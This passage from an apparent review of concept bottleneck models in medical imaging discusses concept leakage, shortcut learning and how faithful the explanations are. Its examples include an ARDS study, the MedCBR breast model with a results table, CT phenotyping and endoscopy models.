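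Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the table. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to unrounded scores, and shows that even uninformative concepts can then give accurate predictions. But rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about a borderline finding.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the diagnosis. The test trains one classifier on the true labels for those concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the second classifier does much better, the scores must contain information besides the concepts.

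### Evidence from medical data

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studied leakage in the records of 1,953 intensive care patients. The task was to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. The original concepts were mostly organ failure scores. The researchers then used a language model to add concepts from doctors' notes and reports, such as pneumonia, heart failure and infiltrates in both lungs. With these additions, the scores contained less information about one another, but the leakage of information about the diagnosis stayed about the same.

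Narain and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the notes reduced leakage, partly because a mutual information score nearly tripled. Their formula for that score compares the predicted diagnosis with the true one, so it mainly measures accuracy. They also argue that the notes are less prone to leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labels. But the clinician who assigned the labels had read the notes, and one of the added concepts was the language model's assessment of whether the patient had ARDS.

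The study is better evidence that named concepts can be shortcuts. Narain and colleagues point out that a blood oxygen measure can be close to the definition of ARDS, so a model can rely on it without learning much else about the disease. But these concepts came from patient records, and there are few comparable measurements of leakage for medical images. RadPRISM's pneumothorax result is suggestive, but RadPRISM isn't a bottleneck model.

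Named scores can also be inaccurate. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), the concept predictor had an average AUROC of 0.80 over 11 concepts. Ranking the concepts by their contribution to the diagnosis put more of the findings that were present near the top than ranking them by probability did. This improves short explanations, but they still depend on the accuracy of the scores.

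### Is some leakage useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that relies only on the listed concepts will have trouble recognizing reptiles. On photographs of birds, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than others when concepts were missing. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and responds properly when an expert corrects its concepts, and he proposes training models to predict well after such corrections.

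His opponents reply that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's predictions, whether or not the scores leak. He accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but regards this as a general problem with neural networks. That answer is less satisfying in radiology, where one reason to name the concepts is to expose shortcuts. A model whose scores leak information about drains could predict more accurately and respond well to corrections on ordinary test data, but still miss a pneumothorax that hasn't been treated.

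A low leakage score doesn't by itself show that the concepts explain the diagnosis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, the extra information about the label carried by the concept scores, in four designs. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so it doesn't need extra information in its concept scores.

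### Adding clinical guidelines

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedCBR, a breast cancer model that also makes its diagnosis from the image embedding. Its concepts describe features such as the shape and margin of a mass. During training, a vision-language model writes a report for each image that relates the findings to BI-RADS, the standard guideline for reporting breast images. It receives the image, its concept labels, its diagnosis and text from the guideline. A CLIP model then learns to match images with these reports while predicting the concepts and the diagnosis in parallel. Finally, a language model uses the predictions and the guideline to write an explanation.

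The researchers compared this arrangement with a strict bottleneck. The figures below are AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100 for breast images, and accuracy for a test on bird species:

| Design | Ultrasound | Mammography | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without concepts | 93.5 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Strict bottleneck | 91.8 | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| Strict bottleneck with guideline text | 92.0 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Concepts and diagnosis side by side | 93.6 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
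| Side by side with guideline text (MedCBR) | 94.2 | 84.0 | 86.1 |

The strict bottleneck lowered accuracy only slightly on breast images but by nearly 19 points on birds, where the concepts evidently left out much of what distinguishes the species. Guideline text slightly improved every version. MedCBR's advantage over plain CLIP on breast images is small compared with the variation between runs, with CLIP's standard deviation at 1.2 points on ultrasound and 2.5 on mammography.

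The drawback of the side-by-side design is that the concepts don't determine the diagnosis. MedCBR could correctly report an irregular margin, diagnose cancer because of something else in the image, and then produce an explanation that cites the margin and the guideline. The explanation would be medically sound, but it wouldn't describe how the model reached its diagnosis. Harmanani and colleagues call the reasoning "auditable", which is fair if it means a doctor can check the stated findings against the image and the guideline.

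### Shortcuts that nobody listed

A long enough list of named observations can make a classifier's shortcut easy to spot. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) extracted 376,194 observations from CT reports and represented each scan as a weighted combination of their directions. It then trained classifiers for 221 diagnoses from patients' records and found the observation whose direction best matched each classifier. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries was the best match for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression.

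The classifiers may have used calcified arteries as a sign of age, since calcification is not evidence of depression or a urinary infection. This would have been hard to see if the observations had no names. Wu and colleagues then restricted each of 86 diagnoses to observations that clinicians considered relevant. This did not lower the average AUROC, which was 0.751 compared with 0.741 before. But each permitted observation still has a continuous weight, which could leak information about age.

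Even 376,194 observations include only what radiologists wrote down, so a shortcut such as extra brightness would probably not appear among them.

A test for a named concept can also miss a shortcut based on that concept. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* examined a model that classified endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. A method that traces predictions back through the model's internal concepts suggested that the model associated instruments with normal images. Pasting instruments into other images lowered accuracy on abnormal images from 0.943 to 0.783. Yet a separate test of the named concept "instrument" had found it insignificant for the normal class.

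Further analysis suggests that "instrument" was too broad a name. The model treated instruments marked with the number 20 as a sign of abnormality, and for bright white instruments the most relevant internal concepts didn't represent instruments. A list of concepts drawn up in advance is unlikely to have distinguished these cases. An auditor could use named concepts to check for shortcuts that clinicians already suspect and unsupervised units to look for others, then test both by editing the images.
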